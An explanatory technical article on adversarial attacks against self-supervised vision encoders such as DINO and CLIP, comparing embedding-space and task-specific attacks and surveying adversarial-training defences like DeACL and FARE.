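# Why adversarial defences for self-supervised vision encoders often fail to transfer across attack types

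## Self-supervised encoders and the attacks made on them

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture contains. Smaller models, called heads, take the embedding as input and produce the answer to a task, such as the name of an object, the outline of a road or the distance to a wall. Training a good encoder costs much more than training a head, so developers often attach many heads to one public encoder. A self-supervised encoder learns from images alone, without labels written by people. The best-known examples are Meta's DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

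An adversarial attack alters an image slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Such attacks are more worrying when tasks share an encoder. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an encoder serving many tasks is a single point of failure for all of them.

### How DINO learns without labels

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, which trains two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher. The training program cuts several random crops from each image and distorts their colours and sharpness. Two of the crops are large, typically covering more than half of the picture, and the rest are small. The student receives all of them and the teacher only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over K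 categories, which have no names and which nobody chose in advance. Training then adjusts the student so that its output on crop B comes close to the teacher's output on crop A of the same image, by minimising the cross-entropy between the two:

loss = − Σₖ P_teacher(A)ₖ · log P_student(B)ₖ

A student network given only an image of a dog's ear must encode something about dogs to match the teacher network's output for an image of most of the dog.

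The teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's past weights and are not trained directly on the loss. After every step, they become λ times their old value plus (1 − λ) times the student's weights, with λ rising from 0.996 towards 1. The two networks could still match perfectly by giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this collapse with two opposing corrections to the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running mean, which stops any one category from dominating, and sharpening exaggerates the differences between categories, which stops the output from becoming uniform across them. When training ends, developers discard the final layers that produced the K categories and keep the rest of the network as the encoder.

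All the distortions in this procedure are random. The student learns to give similar outputs for different crops and colours, but the loss does not involve searching for the change that would disturb the output most, which is what an attacker does.

### Tokens and linear heads

DINO encoders are usually vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and represent each patch by a vector called a patch token. They add one more vector, the CLS token, to gather information from the whole image. Layers of attention then update each token using information from the others. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens and one CLS token. Each of these 197 vectors holds 384 numbers in the small version of DINO and 768 in the base version.

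Researchers usually test such an encoder by freezing it, which keeps its weights fixed, and training a linear head on top. For classification, the head computes one score per class, z = We + b, where e is the CLS token, W is a matrix and b is a vector, and predicts the class with the highest score. With a linear head, Caron and colleagues reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, applies a linear layer to each patch token and enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the image. Depth estimation works in much the same way but predicts distances instead of classes.

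Recent work still uses this arrangement. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 6.7 billion parameters and tokens of 4,096 numbers each. They tested it frozen, with linear heads on the CLS token for classification and on the patch tokens for segmentation and depth. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (November 2026) also used linear heads on DINOv3 for classification and segmentation.

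### Perturbations and the budget

Let x be the clean image, δ the change an attacker makes, and x′ = x + δ the attacked image. The problem is trivial without a limit on δ, since an attacker could replace the whole picture, so researchers fix a perturbation budget ε and a way of measuring the size of δ. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker cannot modify any individual pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*), but can change every pixel at once, each in its own direction.

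Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which papers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range.

### One PGD attack, step by step

Within the budget, the attacker wants the δ that does the most harm. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to look for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack of the field. Given some loss L that measures harm, the rule for one step is

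x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′)) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. (The attacker climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.)

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) ran this version of the attack on DINO encoders, using a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 20 steps. With that budget, a pixel value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108.

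1. The attack adds random noise within the budget to every pixel. Suppose that this one moves to 103.
2. It runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to find whether the loss would rise if this pixel became brighter or darker.
3. It keeps only the sign of that answer and moves the pixel two levels in the favourable direction, here to 105. Every other pixel moves by two levels as well, however large or small its own gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget this is the direction of steepest climb.
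4. It clips. If the pixel goes on to 107 and then 109, the projection returns it to 108.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken 20 steps. The gradient changes as the image changes, so a pixel that rose early on may fall later.

Twenty steps of two levels add up to 40 levels, and the permitted range is only 16 levels wide, so the attack can cross the range and turn back. It still isn't guaranteed to find the worst image, because the loss has many local peaks.

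These settings go back to Mądry and colleagues, who attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Their hardest test used a budget of 8, steps of 2 and 20 iterations. Newer work on DINOv2 uses similar settings. For example, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports results for 20-step PGD at 8/255.

### Two objectives, one optimiser

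Nothing in the procedure says what L has to be. For an encoder f with a head h, two choices matter most.

An embedding-space attack tries to move the embedding as far as possible from where it was:

maximise ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂

The attack needs neither the head nor the correct label y. The random start is essential because for the clean image the distance is at its minimum, zero, and the gradient there gives no direction for increasing it. Kowalczuk and colleagues aimed the attack at the CLS token for classification and at the patch tokens for segmentation and depth.

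A task-specific attack puts the head back in and maximises the task's own error. For classification this is the cross-entropy of the head:

maximise − log p(y | x′), where p comes from the scores h(f(x′))

The gradient now passes through the head before it reaches the encoder. Moving the embedding raises this loss only if it lowers the probability of the correct class, whereas the embedding-space loss rises with movement in any direction. For segmentation, Kowalczuk and colleagues used a variant called SegPGD, which at first concentrates on the pixels that the model still classifies correctly and later gives more weight to those it misclassifies. For depth, they attacked the loss used to train the depth head.

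The tables of Kowalczuk and colleagues label the embedding-space attack "EmbedAttack" and the task-specific attack on classification "PGD", although both use PGD as the optimiser, with nearly identical settings. Other groups also use PGD with different losses. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attack that involves no head, and measures movement of the embedding by the angle between the clean and attacked vectors. Belousov and colleagues likewise keep one PGD loop and change only its loss, using cross-entropy for classification and segmentation, depth error for depth, and the angle between embeddings for image retrieval. A column headed "PGD" in a robustness table usually refers to the task-specific attack, but a claim that a defence "resists PGD" is hard to interpret without knowing which loss the attack maximised.

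### What makes two attacks different

Attacks differ in more than their objective. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses similar categories in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For encoders, the goal is what the attack maximises, the capabilities are the perturbations it may use, and the knowledge is what the attacker knows about the defence. Changing any of the three gives a different attack type, so "fails to transfer across attack types" can refer to a change in any of them.

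Perturbations differ in their size and in the norm that measures it. The ℓ2 norm of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels, changing each by more than an ℓ∞ budget would allow. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and shifting each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 12, far more than typical ℓ2 budgets allow. Other attacks paste a visible patch onto the image and leave the rest untouched. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside a defence's stated limits does not count as breaking it, though it may well show that the defence is of limited use.

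An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from the white-box case, in which the attacker has every weight, to the black-box case, in which the attacker can at most send in images and observe the output. Public encoders fall in between, because anyone can download the encoder but the head may be private. The embedding-space attack suits an attacker in this position well. Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. If a developer filters images before they reach the encoder, an attacker who is unaware of the filter may fail where one who plans for it succeeds. Carlini and colleagues call the informed attacker adaptive and hold that tests without one are of very limited value. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise does not accept a fixed attack on a fixed defence as evidence of robustness to someone who knows the defence.

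Success rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. *Physical AI* (2026) gives this warning for attacks on robots and other embodied systems.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights of the network and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is an attack, in practice a short run of PGD on each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation in S can raise L much on it. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S or losses other than L.

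Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of PGD. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and 46.8% when the attack used a different loss, based on the gap between class scores. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. Both losses, however, use the output of the same classifier, trained end to end with labels. Defences for self-supervised encoders usually have no labels or head to train with, so they replace L with movement of the embedding. Because pretraining a large encoder on attacked images from scratch would take too much compute, they mostly rely on adversarial fine-tuning, which trains an existing encoder further on attacked images.

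### How researchers measure the damage

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst perturbations within that budget, since a stronger attack might find errors that this one missed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows two reasons plain PGD can miss such errors. A badly chosen step size can stop the attack from making progress. And when a classifier is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, so the attack has no direction to follow even if a harmful perturbation lies nearby.

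Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy;
- the same variant with a loss built on the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds that of its best rival, rescaled so that inflated scores cannot hide the gradient;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and up to 5,000 queries to the model.

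Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it does not replace an adaptive attack designed for the particular defence.

Segmentation models are scored by mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels assigned to the class by both the model and the true map, divided by the number assigned to it by either. If a model marks 100 pixels as road, the true road also covers 100, and 50 coincide, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The mIoU is the mean over all classes, and a successful attack pushes it towards zero. Depth models are scored by root mean square error, or RMSE, which is the square root of the mean squared error across pixels.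 A higher RMSE is worse, but no fixed value marks complete failure. For comparison, the frozen DINOv3 encoder with a linear head scores 0.559 mIoU on ADE20k, a varied set of scenes, and an RMSE of 0.309 on the indoor photographs of NYUv2.

### The puzzle

A head receives only the embedding, so if training kept the embedding fixed under every allowed perturbation, no attack could change any head's answer, whatever the attack maximised. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that an encoder fine-tuned to make its embedding hard to move withstood the embedding-space attack but remained almost defenceless against task-specific attacks with the same budget. This is surprising, because such training might be expected to give much of the protection that a fixed embedding would. Small movements of the embedding may be enough to change an answer if they are in the right direction. Alternatively, the training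 may have used the wrong images or too small a budget, in which case a better version of the same defence would work. These explanations predict different results for other encoders, budgets and norms, so evidence from those settings can separate them.

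## What each attack does to an undefended encoder

Without a defence, an encoder fails under both embedding-space and task-specific attacks, but the damage spreads differently. Pulfer and colleagues compared the two types of attack on the small version of DINOv2. They froze the encoder and trained one head for classification and one for segmentation on PascalVOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. On clean images, the classifier was 96.3% accurate and the segmentation head reached an mIoU of 81.4%. Ordinary image degradation barely changed these scores. With JPEG compression at quality 50, for example, they were 95.8% and 81.2%.

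### Five attacks at equal distortion

The embedding-space attack in this comparison tries to turn the embedding away from its original direction. It first computes μ, the mean embedding over a set of training images, and then uses PGD to

minimise cos( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ )

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Subtracting μ matters because the embeddings of some encoders all lie far from the origin on the same side. What they share then gives even unrelated images a high cosine. In practice, centring made the attack only slightly stronger. It lowered accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 0.2% on the base-size DINOv2 and from 9.2% to 6.2% on MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

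The attack ran for 50 steps with the usual cap of 8/255 on any one pixel value. To compare attacks fairly, Pulfer and colleagues also fixed the total distortion, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change in pixel value, so a higher PSNR means a fainter perturbation. They set PSNR to 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels out of 255. Changing every pixel by the full eight levels the cap allows would give a PSNR of about 30 decibels, so these perturbations are roughly a third as large as that maximum.

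| What the attack aims at | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Embedding: CLS token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Embedding: patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Embedding: both | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Classification error | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation error | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Each task-specific attack does the most harm to its own task. The attack on segmentation still leaves 40.6% of images correctly classified, whereas the attack on patch tokens ruins both tasks without using either head. To express this as one number, Pulfer and colleagues defined relative efficiency, the damage an attack does to a task as a percentage of the damage done by that task's own attack:

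η = 100 × (score under the attack − clean score) / (score under the task's own attack − clean score)

For the classification attack's effect on segmentation, this gives (19.8 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4), or 85%. For the segmentation attack's effect on classification, it gives 58%. The patch-token attack reaches 100% on classification and 97% on segmentation.

On the base-size DINOv2, the patch-token attack harmed segmentation slightly more than the segmentation attack did, reducing mIoU to 7.5 compared with 8.9. Both attacks search the same set of perturbations, so the segmentation attack must have missed some more harmful ones. The two kinds of attack do not have such similar effects on every encoder. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 encoders, including I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden image regions. On the huge version of I-JEPA, the embedding-space attack reduced accuracy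 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet to 25.2%, while the classification attack reduced it to 5.2%.

### Why the damage spreads, or doesn't

All the heads use the same tokens, so an attack that changes those tokens drastically leaves every head without usable input. When the attack targeted DINOv2's CLS token, the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked tokens fell to −0.8, almost a complete reversal. A head trained on ordinary embeddings is unlikely to produce the right answer from a token changed that much.

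A task-specific attack has a narrower goal. For a linear head z = We + b, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the embedding e is

Wᵀ(p − y)

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so the gradient is always a combination of differences between rows of W. With 20 classes there are at most 19 independent differences, while the CLS token of the small DINOv2 has 384 dimensions. The attack gains nothing directly from movement in the other 365. Such movement still happens, because the encoder's outputs are not independent of one another, but any harm it does to a second task is a by-product.

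Attacks on one task also affect the other to different degrees. In the six examples that Pulfer and colleagues illustrate, the classification attack usually left the outlines of the predicted segments almost intact and changed only the class assigned to them. The segmentation attack failed to change the image's class in three of the six. The design of the segmentation head may be one reason. Pulfer and colleagues, in their experiments across encoders, joined the CLS token to every patch token before segmentation, so a shift in the CLS token affected every pixel at once. A classification attack would then damage segmentation directly, while a segmentation attack would have no equally direct effect on classification.

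The embedding-space attack also worked on tasks very different from classification. In image retrieval, where a system searches for other photographs of the same building, the attack cut the small DINOv2's mean average precision on easy queries from 82.1 to 0.6. It also affected PaliGemma, which answers questions about images by passing a vision encoder's output to a language model. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on open-ended questions. The attack used only the vision encoder, not the much larger language model.

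Undefended encoders also failed under both kinds of attack in the benchmark by Kowalczuk and colleagues, so a defence has to be judged against a baseline performance close to zero.

### How SegPGD attacks every pixel

Segmentation is harder to attack than classification because the attacker has to change thousands of pixel predictions with one perturbation. Plain PGD is inefficient here because it maximises the average cross-entropy over all pixels. Pixels that the model already misclassifies have large losses and can dominate the gradient, even though raising those losses further does not add errors.

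Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, addressed this by splitting the loss into two parts at every step:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss on correctly classified pixels) + λ · (loss on wrongly classified pixels)

Both parts are sums divided by the total number of pixels. Setting λ to zero throughout seems the obvious choice, but it works badly. The attack then ignores the pixels it has already flipped, and later changes to the image can flip some of them back. SegPGD instead raises λ as the attack proceeds:

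λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, so only correctly classified pixels count. By step 11 it is 0.25, which gives those pixels three times the weight of the others. At the last step it is 0.475, and the two groups count almost equally. The attack begins by breaking new pixels and ends by holding on to the ones it has broken.

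With the same number of steps, SegPGD reached a lower mIoU than PGD on the two segmentation networks that Gu and colleagues tested. Their results also show that a segmentation model that appears robust to a short attack may fail under a longer one. When they trained PSPNet against three-step PGD on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, it scored 28.8 mIoU under 10 steps of PGD, 17.3 under 20 and 4.0 under 100.

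### Self-supervised and supervised encoders compared

An undefended encoder's robustness in one task is also a poor guide to its robustness in another. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels. All eight used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and were trained on the same ImageNet images. The table gives clean scores and average scores under attack for four of the eight, with the encoders frozen. MoCo v3 and SimCLR are self-supervised methods that train an encoder to separate the embeddings of different images.

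| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Other classification datasets | PascalVOC segmentation | Detection of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 80.7 → 35.6 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |

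Under attack, MoCo v3 scored six points higher than the supervised encoder on ImageNet and nine points higher on the other classification datasets. In segmentation, all the encoders fell to between 16.5 and 20.5, and in detection, three of the seven self-supervised encoders scored below the supervised one. Çağatan and colleagues concluded that the attacks on segmentation mainly exploit the segmentation module rather than the encoder.

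That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The classification scores average the results of attacks tailored to each image and of universal perturbations, which apply one fixed pattern to every image. The universal attacks are weaker, and MoCo v3 lost 38% of its ImageNet accuracy to them, compared with 54% to the tailored ones. The segmentation tests used tailored attacks, which may have lowered every encoder's score so much that little difference could remain. The advantage did persist on COCO, a larger detection dataset, where the supervised encoder was the least robust, losing 67% of its score against 50% for the best self-supervised one. On ImageNet, however, DINO, SimCLR and SwAV, another of the seven, finished slightly below the supervised encoder under attack. The safest reading is that self-supervised training gives some encoders a modest advantage in classification, which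 shrinks or disappears in other tasks.

### Attacks made without knowing the task

Researchers were looking for attacks that work across tasks before self-supervised encoders became common. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) argues that attacks built on one task's loss do not carry over to other tasks, and proposes distorting a network's internal features instead. In *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), Jia, Lu and colleagues applied a similar idea to Google's commercial vision services. Their attack degraded image labelling, object detection, text recognition and explicit-content detection without using any of those tasks' losses.

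An attacker can download a public encoder and prepare a perturbation before a developer has chosen a task. But the developer may fine-tune the encoder afterwards, so the attacked network is no longer the one the attacker studied. Ban and Dong (*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, 2022) noticed that fine-tuning changes a network's early layers least, so they looked for a universal perturbation that maximises the average size of the first layer's outputs over many images. They also optimised it on random noise with varying brightness and contrast to make it less dependent on ImageNet's statistics.

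Ban and Dong tested the perturbation on networks fine-tuned for ten classification tasks, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. On a vision transformer pretrained with MAE, the average error under attack was 95.3%. A strong universal attack that used a linear head on the original encoder produced 67.0%. (These rates include images that the model would have misclassified anyway.)

The best layer to attack depends on what the developer does with the encoder later. For a frozen DINOv2, Pulfer and colleagues found the last layer a much better target than earlier ones. Attacking the CLS token there left 7.5% accuracy, against 64.5% for the first layer and 91.1% for the sixth. But their last-layer attack largely stopped working after full fine-tuning. Accuracy on attacked images was 0.2% for the original DINOv2 and 92.4% after they retrained all its weights for classification. It reached only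 10.4% with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only small additions to the network. Çağatan and colleagues found that an encoder's weakness to tailored attacks before fine-tuning no longer predicted its weakness afterwards, but its weakness to universal perturbations still did.

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an attack that needs neither the encoder's training data nor the developer's. It trains a generator network to produce one perturbation, or one small visible patch, to apply to every image. The generator's loss favours moving the embedding away from the original, changing the image's fine texture, and keeping the perturbation small. Changing the texture is meant to compensate for the lack of labels, since an embedding can move some distance and still stay within its own class.

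Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder on 14 self-supervised methods, with a budget of 10/255 for perturbations and 3% of the image for patches. Against DINO encoders trained on ImageNet, the average success rate was 73% for perturbations and 93% for patches. As defences, they tried adding noise to the input, pruning the network, fine-tuning it and adversarially training the encoder. Adversarial training did nothing against the patches. It weakened the perturbations slightly, but a larger budget restored their effect.

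More recent work has changed both the target and the goal. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked the attention mechanism of vision transformers and disrupted tasks from captioning to depth estimation. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, went beyond causing errors and tried to choose the wrong answer. Since the attacker has no labels, a picture x_t takes their place, and the attack tries to

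minimise ‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖₂

If the attacked image's embedding became identical to that of the target image x_t, every head would give both images the same output. An attacker who wants a dog to pass for a sheep therefore needs only a photograph of a sheep to use as x_t, whatever the head was trained to do.

Pulling many different images to one point requires a different perturbation for each, so Lei and colleagues trained a generator to produce a perturbation from each input image. On a vision transformer trained with DINO, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 53% to nearly 100% of images, depending on which datasets the attacker and the developer used. The attack still worked after fine-tuning, with average success rates between 84% and 100% on six convolutional encoders. When they replaced the generator with one shared perturbation, average success on one dataset of animal photographs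 fell from almost 100% to 9%.

### Why defences concentrated on this threat

An attacker who has the public encoder but no head is both realistic and convenient to train against. A company that releases an encoder does not know which tasks others will use it for, but it can measure how far an attack moves an embedding. Several defences are therefore designed around this attacker. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) tests existing methods against AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's perturbations. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) also assumes an attacker who has the encoder but knows little about the task. Robustness Tokens, a defence from the group that ran the five-attack comparison, protects the embedding too.

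On undefended DINOv2, the embedding-space attacks did at least 80% as much damage as the attack designed for each task. This suggested that stopping them would prevent most of the harm, but the figure comes from an encoder whose embedding is easy to move, and it may not hold once training has made large movements difficult. Keeping the task head private does not rule out task-specific attacks either, because anyone with suitable labelled images can train a substitute head on the public encoder.

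## How defences in embedding space train the encoder

Ordinary adversarial training cannot run on unlabelled images, because both the attack and the training step use a loss computed from the label. Early self-supervised methods replaced this loss with one based on how well the encoder could still match an attacked crop to its source image. Later methods used the distance between the attacked embedding and a fixed reference point.

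### Attacking the identity of an image

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced RoCL, which adds attacks to SimCLR. SimCLR takes two random crops of each image and treats them as a matching pair, while crops of all other images in the batch count as non-matching. The encoder and a small extra network, the projector, turn each crop into a vector z, which has 128 numbers in RoCL. The contrastive loss for one crop is

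loss = − log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ]

where z⁺ is the vector of the matching crop, the sum runs over the non-matching vectors z⁻, and τ is a constant, 0.5 in RoCL. Suppose the batch holds only one non-matching crop. If a crop has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with the other crop, the loss is 0.26. If an attack changes these cosines to 0.3 and 0.6, the loss rises to 1.04, and the encoder now places the crop closer to the wrong image.

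RoCL runs PGD on one crop to raise the contrastive loss. Training then pulls together the vectors of the two clean crops and the attacked one. When Kim and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss in the attack with cosine distance, the resulting model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a task-specific attack fell from 40% to 9%.

In the same year, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed ACL in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. ACL uses PGD to perturb both crops jointly so that the contrastive loss rises, then trains the encoder to pull the two attacked crops back together. A second loss term of equal weight pulls the two clean crops together. No term compares an attacked crop with a clean one, so the loss doesn't directly require an attacked image to keep its clean embedding. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values, and ACL keeps separate batch-normalisation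 settings for clean and attacked images because the two produce different statistics. After training, the encoder uses the settings for attacked images.

Both methods attack heavily distorted crops, whereas a real attacker perturbs the whole image. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, therefore applied the perturbation to the undistorted image. Their method, AdvCL, trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to the attacked image, two clean crops and a version containing only the image's fine detail. Moving the attack from the crops to the whole image raised accuracy under PGD by almost seven points.

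AdvCL also addresses an early form of the transfer problem. Fan and colleagues observed that robustness learned on a self-supervised task may not carry over to classification, even when both use the same images. The contrastive loss separates photographs of two different dogs just as it separates a dog from a lorry, so an encoder can become good at recognising individual images under attack without keeping classes apart. AdvCL tries to correct this by clustering the training images using another encoder's embeddings, then running ordinary adversarial training with the cluster numbers as labels, alongside the contrastive loss. This trains the encoder to resist attacks on temporary classification heads, although their classes need not match those of any later task.

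*Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) kept ACL's two pairs of crops but changed the distortions during training. Strong distortions help an encoder learn useful features, but they make the training images unlike the test images. By one statistical measure, this gap was six times as large as with the milder distortions of supervised adversarial training. Some crops from different classes were also almost identical, for example when both showed only a white background, and no encoder can separate such crops under attack.

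Their method, DynACL, starts with distortions at full strength, s = 1, and reduces s in steps every 50 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. It also moves weight from the clean pair to the attacked pair:

loss = (1 − w) · (clean contrastive loss) + (1 + w) · (attacked contrastive loss), with w = ⅔ · (1 − s)

At the start, both terms have a weight of 1. Halfway through, s is 0.5, and the weights are 0.67 and 1.33. An extended version, DynACL++, finishes with a short round of adversarial training on cluster labels. Luo and colleagues added this round because, much like Fan and colleagues, they were concerned that robustness in telling images apart might not transfer fully to telling classes apart.

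All four methods apply the contrastive loss to the projector's output, but developers discard the projector after training. If an attack changes the encoder's output but not the projector's, the loss does not penalise the change. The loss also depends only on relative similarity, so an attack can move a crop some distance in embedding space without raising the loss much, if the crop stays much closer to its partner than to other images.

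### DeACL and its frozen teacher

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeACL, a method that separates learning visual features from learning to resist attacks. The first stage is ordinary self-supervised training, usually with SimCLR. The second stage freezes the resulting encoder as a teacher and trains a student that starts as a copy of it. For each image x, the teacher's embedding f_T(x) serves as the student's target, much as a label would in supervised training.

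Let D(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b), which is zero when two vectors point the same way. The attack looks for the image x′ within the budget that

maximises D( f_S(x′), f_T(x) )

where f_S is the student. It takes five PGD steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The gradients come from the student's current weights, so the training program makes new attacks as the student changes. The student then learns by minimising

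D( f_S(x), f_T(x) ) + λ · D( f_S(x′), f_S(x) ), with λ = 2

The first term keeps the student's clean embeddings close in direction to the teacher's, which preserves what the teacher learned. The second pulls the attacked embedding towards the student's own clean embedding, whereas the attack measures distance from the teacher's embedding. Zhang and colleagues also tried pulling the attacked embedding directly to the teacher's, but this worked less well. They took the two-part structure from TRADES, a supervised method with one term for accuracy and another for the difference between clean and attacked outputs.

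Suppose that the student's clean embedding is 10 degrees from the teacher's and that an attack turns it by 30 degrees. The first term is 0.015 and the second is 2 × 0.134, or 0.268. If further training halves the attack's effect to 15 degrees, the second term falls to 0.068, about a quarter of what it was. Removing large rotations therefore lowers the loss much more than removing the smaller ones that remain.

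The loss constrains only angles. An attack that changed an embedding's length but not its direction would add nothing to either term. It could still change the prediction of a linear head, z = We + b, because We scales with the embedding while b stays the same.

Each image has its own target, so the student cannot lower the first term by giving every image the same output. The second stage therefore does not need non-matching images. Zhang and colleagues also dropped the projector and the strong distortions. Applying strong distortions to the attacked images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45% to below 8%.

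Separating the stages also saves computation. In a rough illustration by Zhang and colleagues, self-supervised learning needs ten times as many training steps as supervised learning, and making attacks slows each step sevenfold. Combining the two stages multiplies the computation by 70, while running them in turn multiplies it by about 17. The first stage is already complete for a public encoder such as DINO, so a developer needs to run only the second. This is how Kowalczuk and colleagues made the fine-tuned DINO encoder that failed against task-specific attacks.

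### FARE and the original embedding

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) aimed to protect CLIP, an encoder that was already part of larger systems. OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions, so it is not self-supervised in the sense used for DINO. Several models that answer questions about images pass CLIP's output to a language model. If fine-tuning changed the embeddings of clean images, developers would have to retrain the parts of these systems that depend on those embeddings.

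Their method, FARE, needs neither captions nor labels. With f₀ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and f for the one in training, the loss for an image is

max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ f(x′) − f₀(x) ‖₂²

The training loss is the largest squared distance an attack can create between the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. Schlarmann and colleagues approximated this maximum with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), using a perturbation budget of 2/255 or 4/255. They trained for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

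FARE has no separate term for clean images because its maximum is taken over all allowed values of x′, including the unperturbed image x. If the true maximum for an image is r², then the new clean embedding and every attacked embedding lie within r of f₀(x). No attack within the budget can therefore move the new embedding more than 2r from its clean position.

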